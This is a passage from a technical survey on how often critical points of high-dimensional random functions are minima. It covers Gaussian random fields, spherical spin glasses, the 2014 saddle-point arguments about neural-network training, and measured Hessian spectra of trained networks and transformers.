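e^(−Λ²) · e^((m − Λ)²/2),

which is largest at Λ = −m. The spectrum at a typical critical point is therefore centred on 2m, and its lower edge reaches zero when m = √(N/2). In 100 dimensions this is a curvature of 7.1 instead of 14.1.

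In Auffinger and Zeng's theorem, the total number of critical points has a transition at the same value of m, which the physicist Yan Fyodorov had found in 2004 for isotropic fields. The average number of critical points grows exponentially with N when the bowl is weaker than this, but not when it is stronger, in which case the function is nearly as simple as the bowl.

### How height determines the index

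So far the share of minima has been an average over critical points at all heights. Low points of a random function tend to curve upward and high points downward, so the odds that a critical point is a minimum depend on its height. Let h be the height in standard deviations from the mean, and let q be the share of the variance of Λ that the height accounts for. In Azaïs and Delmas's formula for the Hessian at a given height, Λ is still Gaussian, with mean √(q/2)·h and variance (1 − q)/2.

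The value of q depends on the range of length scales in the field, and lies between 0 and 1 for any covariance function that is valid in every dimension. *The Distribution of Vacua in Random Landscape Potentials* (Low, Hotchkiss and Easther, 2020) illustrates the two extremes. The value is small if small ripples sit on much larger swells, because a ripple can form a minimum high on a swell. It is close to 1 if the field varies mainly on a single scale, because nearly all the minima then lie low.

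Multiplying the density of Λ at a given height by e^(Λ²/2), for the determinant, gives the most likely value at a critical point,

Λ = √(2q)·h/(1 + q).

The typical index is the number of eigenvalues in a semicircle that lie below this value. At the mean height it is N/2. It falls as the height falls, and it reaches zero when Λ = −√(2N), that is, at

h_c = −(1 + q)√(N/q).

This is Bray and Dean's critical energy, below which almost all critical points are minima. Almost all critical points higher than −h_c, which lies above the mean, are maxima.

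Just above the critical energy, Bray and Dean find that the fraction of negative eigenvalues is about 0.60 times the 3/2 power of the relative distance from that energy, because the semicircle has few eigenvalues near its edge. At 0.9h_c about 2% of the eigenvalues are negative, and at 0.5h_c about 20%. Computer simulations of glass-forming liquids had mostly found a straight-line relation instead, for fractions up to about 0.1. Bray and Dean suggest that real glasses may have a different kind of landscape from a Gaussian field. They also note that the simulations started from equilibrium configurations and looked for critical points nearby, which may have biased the sample.

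Most minima lie near h = −2√(qN), which is above the critical energy unless q = 1. For q = 1/2 and N = 100, most minima are about 14 standard deviations below the mean, and the critical energy is about 21 below. At the height of a typical minimum, about 11% of the Hessian's eigenvalues at a typical critical point are negative, so saddles greatly outnumber minima there.

Such depths are many standard deviations from the mean, and a field reaches them only in a large enough region. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (Azaïs and Delmas, 2025) calculates how large the region must be for a field with covariance exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two points and ℓ is the correlation length. The average number of minima in a ball, or of saddles of any fixed index, falls exponentially with N if the ball's radius is below eℓ ≈ 2.7ℓ and grows exponentially if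 the radius is larger.

For other covariance functions there are two critical radii. Between them, the lowest minima and the lowest saddles of each fixed index appear at the same height, to leading order in N. Beyond the larger radius, the critical points form layers. The lowest layer contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddles of index 1, and each later layer adds one more index. The layers lie below the critical energy, where Λ is outside the semicircle, and each negative eigenvalue requires moving one more charge out to Λ.

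### Where the N² law returns

Consider the critical points at the mean height, h = 0. Here Λ has mean zero and the smaller variance (1 − q)/2, so reaching −√(2N) has a probability of about exp(−2N/(1 − q)). With the factor e^N from the determinant, the probability that such a critical point is a minimum is about

exp(−N(1 + q)/(1 − q)).

This agrees with Yamada and Vilenkin's formula for a fixed height. For q = 1/2 the formula gives e^(−3N), and for q = 0.9 it gives e^(−19N). The decay is still exponential in N, but the rate grows without limit as q approaches 1. When the rate is comparable with N, squeezing the spectrum becomes as likely as shifting it, and the formula no longer applies.

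At q = 1 the height determines Λ completely, and the Hessian at a given height is a GOE matrix plus a fixed multiple of the identity. The multiple is zero at the mean height, so the probability of a minimum there decays as 3^(−N²/4) to leading order, because the determinant changes the exponent only by terms of order N. Among covariance functions that are valid in every dimension, only the Gaussian one, exp(−ar²) for some constant a, has q = 1. Bray and Dean note that it is often used in simulations of diffusion in random media.

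In cosmology, the height of a minimum is the energy density of a possible vacuum. Low and colleagues set the mean height to zero energy and calculated that, for the Gaussian covariance at N = 100, only a fraction of about 10^−1197 of the minima lie above zero.

Azaïs and Delmas's exact formula provides a check on the published value. For this covariance, the number of minima above the mean height is proportional to the average of exp(−L²/2) over GOE matrices of size 101, where L is the lowest eigenvalue and matrices with L ≤ 0 count as zero. When L is positive it is tiny, so the average is almost exactly P_101, or about 2 × 10^−1234. The corresponding average for all minima is about 7 × 10^−37, based on the share of minima in the table above. The fraction of minima above the mean height is therefore about 3 × 10^−1198, within a factor of four of the published value.

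String theorists often assume that a landscape with 10^500 minima must contain some with a small positive energy like that of our universe. Low and colleagues offer their result as a counterexample, since a Gaussian landscape can have that many minima and probably none above zero. The conclusion depends on the covariance function. Low and colleagues measure its effect by γ, the magnitude of the correlation between the height and the average curvature, and γ² is close to q when N is large. At a fixed γ below 1, the share of minima above zero falls roughly exponentially with N, and for γ = 0.9 and N = 30 it is about 1 in 10^50.

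### Spherical spin glasses

The height also fixes the shift in a well-studied model from the physics of disordered magnets. The spherical p-spin model assigns to each point σ on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions the energy

H(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J_{i₁…i_p} σ_{i₁}…σ_{i_p},

where the coefficients are independent standard Gaussian numbers and p is at least 3. The energy is a homogeneous polynomial of degree p, so its slope in the outward direction is p/√N times its value. Since the sphere curves away from its tangent plane, this slope adds −pH/N to the curvature in every direction along the sphere. The remaining part of the Hessian is a GOE matrix independent of the energy. At a critical point of energy −uN, the Hessian is therefore, up to scale and with one dimension fewer,

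J + √(2N)(u/E_∞)I, with E_∞ = 2√((p − 1)/p).

The lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero at the threshold energy −E_∞N, which is −1.633N for p = 3.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, used the Kac–Rice formula to find the average number of critical points of each index below any given energy. Auffinger and Gold (2020), in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, restate the results. The total number of critical points grows as e^(½ln(p−1)·N). For each fixed index the exponent per dimension is smaller by (p − 2)/p, so the share of minima decays as

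e^(−N(p−2)/p).

For p = 3, the fraction of critical points that are minima is e^(−N/3), much larger than the coin-flip value of 2^(−N). Minima are more common than the coin-flip value for every p up to 6.

For each fixed index, the exponent rises with the energy up to −E_∞N and is constant above it, so almost all critical points of low index are below the threshold. The form of the Hessian also implies that at an energy above the threshold by a fixed fraction of N, a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues would normally be negative. The probability that nearly all the eigenvalues are positive there is of order e^(−cN²). At half the threshold energy, c is about 0.038, so for N = 100 a critical point has only positive eigenvalues with probability about 10^−165. For p = 3 there are about 10^15 critical points in total, so almost certainly none of the minima is that high.

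The minima and the saddles of low index therefore lie in a narrow band of energies. For p = 3, the lowest minima are at about −1.657N and the lowest saddles of index 1 at about −1.653N. Saddles of higher index first appear at successively higher energies, all below −1.633N, so the critical points are in layers like those in the larger balls above.

These results are averages, and an average can be misleading if a few exceptional functions have most of the critical points. Auffinger and Gold rule this out for the p-spin model by showing that, inside the band, the number of critical points of a given index below a given energy, divided by its average, tends to 1 as N grows.

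*Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) describes how Auffinger and Ben Arous extended the average counts to mixed models, whose energy is a sum of polynomials of different degrees. In these models, two points with the same energy can have different outward slopes, and the spectrum shifts with the slope rather than the energy. A minimum at an unusually high energy therefore needs only an unusual slope, which has a probability exponentially small in N, as in a Gaussian field with q below 1.

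## How did the argument reach machine learning, and what did the first experiments find?

Training a neural network means adjusting its N weights, the numbers on the connections between its units, to reduce the loss, a function of those weights that measures the network's errors. Most training methods follow the slope of the loss downhill, and researchers long worried that these methods would stop at local minima much worse than the best one. In 2014 Pascanu and colleagues used the theory of random matrices and random fields to argue that saddle points are the real obstacle in high dimensions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, extended the argument and made the first measurements on networks. The measurements seemed to confirm the theory, but later tests of the methods used to find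 critical points suggest that many of the measured points were not critical.

### Why saddle points might slow training

Near a critical point, the slope along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian is λ_i v_i, where v_i is the distance from the point in that direction. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it leaves a saddle along the directions of negative curvature. It does so slowly if the curvature is small. With a curvature of −0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the distance from the saddle grows by 0.1% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to grow a thousandfold. The loss hardly changes during those steps, so the saddle looks like a minimum.

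Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the eigenvalue, which makes the step −v_i in every direction. This is efficient near a minimum, but it leads toward the critical point even if that point is a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by |λ_i| instead, which reverses the step in directions of negative curvature. They tested this "saddle-free" method on a seven-hidden-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Ordinary training had stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. The new method reduced the error to 0.57, compared with the best earlier result of 0.69. The improvement doesn't prove that a saddle caused the stall, because dividing by the curvature also speeds up progress along directions of small positive curvature.

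### Three arguments with different rates

Both papers combine three arguments for the rarity of minima, and each argument implies a different rate.

One version of the argument treats the signs of the eigenvalues as independent coin flips. Dauphin and colleagues write that an eigenvalue of a large Gaussian matrix is positive with probability 1/2, and that it becomes exponentially unlikely "to randomly pick all eigenvalues to be positive or negative". If the signs are independent, all N eigenvalues are positive with probability 2^−N. Aghajanyan (2016), in *Charged Point Normalization*, notes that the signs of N eigenvalues divide the space of possible eigenvalues into 2^N regions, of which one corresponds to minima and one to maxima. Aghajanyan adds that this count doesn't determine the probability of each region without the joint density of the eigenvalues. For the GOE that density is known,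 and it gives the all-positive region a probability far below 2^−N.

Another argument appeals to Wigner's semicircle law, which describes how many eigenvalues of a typical matrix are positive, but not how likely it is that all of them are. For a GOE matrix, that probability decreases exponentially in N², so "exponentially unlikely", which suggests a decrease exponential in N, is a large understatement.

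The papers draw their main conclusion from Bray and Dean's theory of Gaussian random fields, in which the index of a typical critical point rises with its height. Here the rate depends on the height and on q, the fraction of the variance in the Hessian's common shift that is due to height.

| Model | Probability that every eigenvalue is positive |
|---|---|
| Independent signs | 2^−N |
| GOE matrix | about 3^(−N²/4) |
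| Isotropic Gaussian field, critical points at all heights | about e^−N |
| The same field, critical points at the mean height, q = 1/2 | about e^(−3N) |

"Exponentially rare" is therefore accurate for most Gaussian fields, but minima at the mean height can still be numerous, because the number of critical points can also grow exponentially with N. In a field with q = 1/2, only a fraction e^(−2N) of the minima lie near the mean height. But the average number of minima in a ball is proportional to its volume, so a ball with e² ≈ 7.4 times the radius contains about as many minima near the mean height as the smaller ball contains at all heights. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that a random Gaussian error function "has no local minima with high error", which does not follow from an exponential rate. Their conclusion would be much closer to the truth under the N² law, because the radius would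 then have to grow exponentially with N to make up for the rarity of such minima.

Pascanu and colleagues also assume that Bray and Dean's curve, which gives the typical index at a given height, gives the typical height at a given index too. However, unless q = 1, most minima lie above the height at which the typical index reaches zero, although they are still much lower than typical points.

Later papers have often repeated the word "exponentially" without the qualifications. For instance, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) summarises the 2014 result by saying that critical points become more "exponentially likely" to be saddles as the error rises, but does not mention the height-dependent rate or the assumptions about the field.

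### The first measurements

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the critical points of real networks follow Bray and Dean's curve. They used small networks and shrank the images of two standard data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), to 10 × 10 pixels so that they could compute the whole Hessian. The main text describes networks with one hidden layer, but the appendix mentions three-layer networks for CIFAR-10.

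They searched for critical points with Newton's method, whose attraction to saddles is normally a weakness but was useful here. For MNIST, they ran 200 searches. Half began from weights that the network had passed through in one of 20 training runs, with a little random noise added, and half began near random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for different lengths of time and started searches from the saved weights.

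The index rose with the error, and the points lay close to a single curve, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues also shifted left as the error rose. But their distribution was not a semicircle, and it had a large peak at zero, which Dauphin and colleagues interpreted as a sign of plateaus around the critical points.

This agreement is only qualitative. Many models besides an isotropic Gaussian field are consistent with a rising curve. The experiment also did not measure how the share of minima changes with N, so it could not distinguish between 2^−N, e^−N and 3^(−N²/4).

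### A network as a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues gave no theoretical reason why a network's loss should resemble a Gaussian field. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) gave one in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* by turning a simplified network into the spherical spin glass described in the previous section.

Their network has H layers of weights, a single output and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value times the H weights along it, or nothing if a unit on the path blocks the signal. To get from this sum to a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues assume that

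- every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network one input feeds many paths;
- every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs, although in a real network the inputs and weights decide which units block;
- the network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ^H is the number of paths, and every product of H of these weights occurs equally often;
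- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

They also need the loss to be linear in the output. The hinge loss, one of the two losses they consider, is zero for examples that the network classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. They replace this rule with a coin flip that is independent of the output.

The result is the spherical p-spin energy with p = H and Λ variables. Λ is usually much smaller than the number of weights. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output has 2,525 weights and 2,500 paths of length two, so Λ = √2,500 = 50.

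The theorems of Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý then imply that, for large Λ, all minima and low-index saddles lie in a band of low energies. Choromanska and colleagues infer that the minima of large networks are about equally good. This inference is weaker for deeper networks. By their formulas, the lowest minimum is 1.5% below the upper edge of the band for H = 3 and about 12.5% below it for H = 10.

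According to their abstract, the number of minima outside the band falls exponentially with network size. In this model it falls faster, at a rate of order e^(−cΛ²) at a fixed distance above the band, because the energy fixes the shift of the Hessian. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the mapping to networks whose connections can skip layers, and obtains a spin glass that mixes polynomials of several degrees. In such mixed models, minima at unusually high energies are only exponentially rare.

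To test the theory, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10 × 10 MNIST images. After rescaling, the test losses of the larger networks clustered more tightly. In simulated spin glasses, the energies at which gradient descent stopped also clustered more tightly when there were more variables. However, the networks had only one hidden layer, so H = 2. The spin-glass energy is then a quadratic function on a sphere, and its critical points are the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. Only two of its 2Λ critical points are minima, and they are negatives of each other. The theory therefore predicts no band of many minima for these networks, so it does not explain the clustering.

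They also computed the Hessian where training stopped. After they set all eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero, the solutions were either minima or saddles with about 1% negative eigenvalues, which is dozens of downhill directions in a network with thousands of weights.

Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption about active paths. If it held, every unit would be active for about the same share of the inputs. They trained networks to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST and found that this share varied widely from unit to unit. Some networks with random weights came closer to satisfying the assumption.

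Baskerville and colleagues also removed the restriction to ReLUs by approximating other activation functions with straight line segments. This adds a fixed term to the spin-glass energy but leaves the exponential growth rates of the numbers of critical points unchanged, so the result is not specific to ReLUs. It also shows a limitation of the model, which hardly changes with the activation function even though that choice can greatly affect training. They also note that the Hessians of real networks have spectra very different from the semicircle that a spin glass implies.

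### A network whose critical points are known

Spin glasses left open whether Dauphin and colleagues had found critical points in the first place. Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019), in *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, checked the search methods on a network for which theory supplies the complete answer. It has 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs, and its units are linear, so they pass on every signal. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had described the critical points of such networks in 1989. Each corresponds to a choice of at most 4 of the 16 principal directions of the data, which gives

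1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517

critical points, if one counts different weights that represent the same choice as a single point. One of them is a minimum and 2,516 are saddles.

Dauphin and colleagues cite Baldi and Hornik's result as consistent with the theory of Gaussian fields, because every critical point except the global minimum is a saddle. But the proportions are very different. The network has 128 weights, and 16 directions at the minimum are flat because the network can represent the same solution in many ways. If coin flips decided whether the loss curved up or down in each of the other 112 directions, the share of critical points that are minima would be 2 × 10^−34. The actual share is 1/2,517. More generally, a network with n inputs and n/2 hidden units has N = n² weights and roughly 2^n critical points, so the share of minima falls only as about 2^(−√N).

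Frye and colleagues ran three search methods on this network and compared the results with the known points. All three could find true critical points, but identifying them reliably required the squared length of the gradient to be below 10^−10. Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri had used 10^−6 in a 2017 study that reported a similar index–error curve, and Dauphin and colleagues reported no cutoff. With looser cutoffs, the points had the wrong errors and indices but still formed a curve of roughly the right shape. Weights taken directly from a training run, without any search, produced the same shape.

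The searches also oversampled critical points at low error. Choosing starting points evenly over training time, as Dauphin and colleagues did, made this bias worse than choosing them evenly over the loss. Adding noise to the starting points only partly reduced the bias.

### Searches that stop where the slope is not zero

Networks with nonlinear units cause a more serious problem. Newton's method tries to bring the gradient g to zero by taking a step p that solves Hp = −g, where H is the Hessian. If some eigenvalues of H are zero and g points along their eigenvectors, no step shrinks the gradient to first order, and the search can stop even though the gradient is not zero.

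Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such places gradient-flat and illustrate them with a polynomial. Its dependence on one of its two variables is

x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

The only critical point is at x = −3. At x = √2 the second derivative is zero and the slope is 3.34, lower than anywhere nearby. A search that works by reducing the slope can get stuck there, just as gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

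They then ran 100 searches on an autoencoder with two hidden layers and MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% of the searches had reached likely critical points, 28% had ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58% had reached neither. In 99 searches, at least half of the gradient lay in the flat directions of the Hessian at some stage.

The most gradient-flat points from these searches reproduced the 2014 curve, in which the index rises with the error and there are no minima at high error. Most of these points were not critical points, and the few likely critical points did not follow the curve. They all had the same error as a network whose weights are all zero, and their index was low but not zero.

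That doesn't prove the points found in 2014 were wrong. Frye and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment exactly because the 2014 paper omits some details, and their networks were very small. But they point out that in Dauphin and colleagues' plots, the saddle-free method stopped with a gradient of order 1, only about ten times smaller than during training. If the searches for critical points ended at similar values, the points were probably not critical.

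The index–error curve would be weak evidence even if all the points were critical, because a Gaussian field has a similar curve at ordinary points. At a given height, the typical shift of the Hessian at a critical point is 2/(1 + q) times the average shift at an ordinary point, a factor between 1 and 2. The index therefore rises with height at both kinds of point, and for q = 1 the two curves are the same. Such a curve in a network shows that the loss tends to have more negative curvature where it is higher, but we can infer little from it about the number of minima.

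### Counting without a search

The Kac–Rice formula avoids these problems because it gives the average number of critical points without finding any of them. It is much harder to apply to a training loss than to a Gaussian field, since a loss is a sum over data. *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli, 2019) shows how to apply it to models with a single layer of weights, whose loss depends on a d-dimensional weight vector θ only through the products x_i·θ with n Gaussian data vectors x_i. The number of examples per weight, α = n/d, stays fixed as d grows.

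The Hessian of such a loss is

(1/n) Σ c_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where c_i is the second derivative of the i-th example's loss with respect to x_i·θ. If every c_i were positive, this would be like the Wishart matrices of an earlier section, which never have negative eigenvalues. A non-convex loss allows some c_i to be negative.

This form rules out the N² law at a typical point if the c_i can be positive. Suppose each is independently positive with probability p. All n of them are then positive with probability pⁿ, which makes the Hessian positive definite when n is above d. Since n = αd, the probability that every eigenvalue is positive is at least p^(αd), which decays only exponentially in d. In a GOE matrix, about N²/2 independent entries must jointly take unlikely values, but here it is enough for the n coefficients to be positive.

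Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, study phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector θ* when one knows the sizes of the products x_i·θ* but not their signs. With y = x_i·θ and y* = x_i·θ*, each example has the loss

(y² − y*²)² / (a + y*²)

for a positive constant a. Its second derivative in y is positive when y² exceeds y*²/3. If θ is perpendicular to θ* and both have length 1, then y and y* are independent standard Gaussians, and this happens with probability exactly 2/3. With two examples per weight, the Hessian at a random such θ therefore has only positive eigenvalues with a probability of at least (4/9)^d, or about 10^−35 for d = 100. (This ignores the extra curvature term that comes from keeping θ at length 1.)

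Maillard and colleagues predict the average number of critical points at each error and the spectrum of the Hessian there, and derive an upper bound on the number of local minima. The bound implies that, above a finite value of α, there are no poor minima on average, although saddles with few negative eigenvalues remain at every finite α. When they ran gradient descent with d = 512, the Hessian's eigenvalues at the minima where it got stuck had almost exactly the predicted distribution. The predictions for where minima disappear are less certain than this match, because the derivation is at a physicist's level of rigour and averages can exceed typical numbers.

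Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, prove a formula for how fast the average number of local minima can grow in a related class of models. Above a constant number of examples per weight, the growth rate is zero, and all the minima have the same errors in the limit. Earlier general results needed a number of examples proportional to d ln d, where d is the number of weights. Montanari and Saeed also ran gradient descent from 30 random starts per data set on a regression with 200 weights that limits the influence of outliers. With enough data, every start led to the same minimum, but with less data, different starts led to very different minima.

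In these models, whether poor minima exist depends on the amount of data per weight, a quantity that doesn't appear in coin flips or the GOE. It also depends on the structure of the data. *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (Tsironis and Moustakas, 2025) extends the count to data vectors with correlated entries.

The counts do not yet extend to deep networks. In *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025) derive an upper bound on the number of local minima that also covers networks with one hidden layer of k units, but they evaluate it for convex losses, which have no poor minima. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) classifies every critical point exactly for a network with one hidden layer. The hidden units in that network cube their input, and the target is a straight line.

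Real networks also break a condition of the usual Kac–Rice formula. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026), which applies the formula to functions with kinks, states the condition that, with probability 1, the derivative matrix must be nonsingular at every point counted. For the critical points of a smooth loss, that matrix is the Hessian, so none of its eigenvalues may be zero.

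Duplicating a hidden unit violates this. If the copy has the same incoming weights as the original, and the two share the original's outgoing weight in any proportion, the network computes the same function. A critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points of the larger one. Along that line the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so the chance that all its eigenvalues are strictly positive is zero. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports that the number of such lines grows factorially with the width of the network. In small networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), gradient descent converges to saddles on many of these lines. Adding bias terms removes almost all of these attracting saddles, but the lines remain.

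## What do the Hessians of trained networks look like, and what does a random-matrix model get right?

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the sum of a Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, and a residual matrix, which supplies the negative curvature and shrinks as the network fits its data. Measured spectra therefore differ greatly from a semicircle, with most eigenvalues close to zero and a few large ones separate from the rest. Random-matrix theory describes the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues very well, but the N² law depends on how all the eigenvalues are arranged.

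### The Gauss–Newton part and the residual part

Take a network with N weights and one output, and let r_i be its residual on example i, the output minus the target. With n examples, the squared loss is

L = (1/2n) Σ r_i².

Its gradient is (1/n) Σ r_i ∇r_i. Differentiating again with the product rule gives two sums:

H = (1/n) Σ ∇r_i ∇r_iᵀ + (1/n) Σ r_i ∇²r_i.

The first sum is the Gauss–Newton part G. Its curvature along any direction v is (1/n) Σ (v·∇r_i)², which cannot be negative. The second sum, the residual part R, adds up the curvature of the network's output, weighted by the residuals, and can have either sign.

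If the network fits every example exactly, all the residuals are zero, so R vanishes and H equals G. For any N, H then has no negative eigenvalues, because the loss is zero, the lowest value it can take.

When the network doesn't fit the data exactly, R almost always adds some negative curvature. The output of a ReLU network is linear in each weight separately, as long as no unit switches on or off. Its second derivative with respect to each weight is therefore zero, so R's diagonal is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless R itself is zero, some of them must be negative.

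Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy instead. Such a network has k outputs f₁, …, f_k, one per class, and turns them into probabilities p_c proportional to e^(f_c). The loss on an example is −ln p for the correct class. Applying the chain rule twice gives

H = (1/n) Σ_i [J_iᵀ S_i J_i + Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic) ∇²f_c(x_i)],

where J_i holds the derivatives of the k outputs on example i, and y_ic is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix S_i has entries p_c − p_c² on the diagonal and −p_c p_d off it. For any vector u, uᵀS_i u is the variance of a quantity that equals u_c with probability p_c. The first term is therefore a Gauss–Newton part without negative eigenvalues, as before.

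The residual part behaves differently here, because p_c − y_c never reaches zero while the weights are finite. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, calls it a misconception that the Hessian becomes the Gauss–Newton matrix once a classifier makes no training errors. With two classes and one output f, a correct answer given with probability 0.99 has a coefficient of 0.01 in R and 0.0099 in G, so both parts shrink together. R does shrink relative to G, but slowly. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling up all the weights increases the ratio of G to R in proportion to the output, which grows only as the logarithm of the odds. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the loss a hundredfold but only halves R relative to G. With squared loss, the same cut in the loss would reduce the residuals tenfold.

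### An example with 100 weights

Let a network have one input, fixed at 1, 50 linear hidden units and one output, so that

f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₀v₅₀.

The network has 100 weights and a single training example with target 1. The residual is r = f − 1, and the entries of its gradient are the v_i followed by the u_i. The gradient of the loss is r∇r, so at a critical point either r = 0 or all the weights are zero.

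When all the weights are zero, G is zero and r is −1. R then couples each u_i to its v_i with an entry of −1, which gives 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 50 of −1. This saddle's index, 50, is the most likely one under both the coin-flip model and the GOE. Where r = 0, the Hessian is ∇r∇rᵀ, which has one positive eigenvalue and 99 zeros. These minima form a 99-dimensional surface, so we cannot express their frequency as a share of the critical points.

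The table follows the Hessian along the line on which all 100 weights are equal.

| Each weight | Output | Loss | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (50 times), −1 (50 times) |
| 0.134 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.7 (once), 0.1 (50 times), −0.1 (49 times) |
| 0.141 | 1 | 0 | 2 (once), 0 (99 times) |
| 0.148 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 2.3 (once), 0.1 (49 times), −0.1 (50 times) |

When the loss is 0.005, or 1% of its value at zero weights, the network already has about as many negative eigenvalues as a typical GOE matrix, but they are small. Their number jumps from 0 at the solution to 49 or 50 on either side of it, while their size changes smoothly. For trained networks, the size of the negative eigenvalues is therefore usually more informative than their number.

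### How many eigenvalues must be zero

With squared loss, G is a sum of nk rank-one matrices, one for each example and output, so its rank is at most nk. With cross-entropy the limit is n(k − 1), because adding the same number to all k outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the number of weights N exceeds nk, G has at least N − nk zero eigenvalues.

The limit matters for networks of ordinary size. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits in ten classes. A network of their type with 100 hidden units has 79,510 weights, but the Gauss–Newton part of its Hessian, G, has at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 88% of G's eigenvalues are zero. One of Granziol's image classifiers has 15.3 million weights and 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so at least two thirds of G's eigenvalues are zero.

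At an exact fit with squared loss, the probability that every eigenvalue is strictly positive is therefore zero in a large network. It is more useful to ask whether any eigenvalue is negative. G is zero along at least N − nk directions, where the curvature of H comes from R alone. All the eigenvalues of H can be non-negative only if R has no negative curvature along any of these directions.

The same count limits where critical points can lie. With squared loss and one output, a critical point requires Σ r_i ∇r_i = 0. If the n gradients are linearly independent, which is possible only when N is at least n, the only solution is r_i = 0 for every example. So the gradients must be linearly dependent at any critical point with positive error. The saddle in the example meets this condition because its single gradient is zero.

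### A bulk at zero and a few outliers

Researchers can calculate all the eigenvalues exactly for networks with up to some tens of thousands of weights. For larger networks, they multiply the Hessian by vectors, which takes about as much computation as two gradients per vector and does not require writing the matrix down. The Lanczos method starts from a random direction and performs this multiplication m times. It produces a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian, each with a number that estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues near it.

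The method finds the largest positive and negative eigenvalues first and can't clearly separate those near zero. An estimated value of 10^−6 could represent millions of exact zeros or a mixture of tiny positive and negative eigenvalues, so *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its absolute value exceeds 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue. The network with output 0.9 in the table has 49 negative eigenvalues by that rule, but it would have none if the output were 0.999.

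Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessian spectra and found a pattern that later work has confirmed many times. After training, most eigenvalues formed a bulk at zero, and a few large positive ones lay outside it. Enlarging the network sharpened the bulk but did not move the outliers. In a smaller test, networks of 18 to 434 weights had to separate two clouds of points in the plane, and two eigenvalues lay clearly outside the bulk. When the clouds overlapped more, these two eigenvalues grew by well over their normal variation between runs.

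The outliers fit the form of G. If n gradients of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, G has n eigenvalues of 1/n, but if they all point the same way, it has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1. Examples from the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a classifier should have about as many outliers as classes. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues, and Vardan Papyan, found roughly this number in much larger image classifiers around 2019.

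Sagun and colleagues also noted that the trained networks still had small negative eigenvalues, and that the gradient was small but not zero, so strictly the networks had not reached critical points. The same is true of almost every network whose spectrum has been measured since.

### Language models

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurements so far of a language model's Hessian. They trained transformers with 150 million weights, plus embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, using the optimiser Adam and batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They then ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on 10 million tokens, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

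The rank limit forces no zeros here because there are 8,192 possible tokens, which puts the limit at about 80 billion, far more than the number of weights. The spectrum has a long tail instead of a bulk at exactly zero. In this tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as a power of i, about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between the 100,000th and the 10-millionth eigenvalue, the spectrum of G falls by a factor of about 80. With the two smaller batch sizes, a group of larger eigenvalues precedes the tail, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary, which is the language-model equivalent of one outlier per class.

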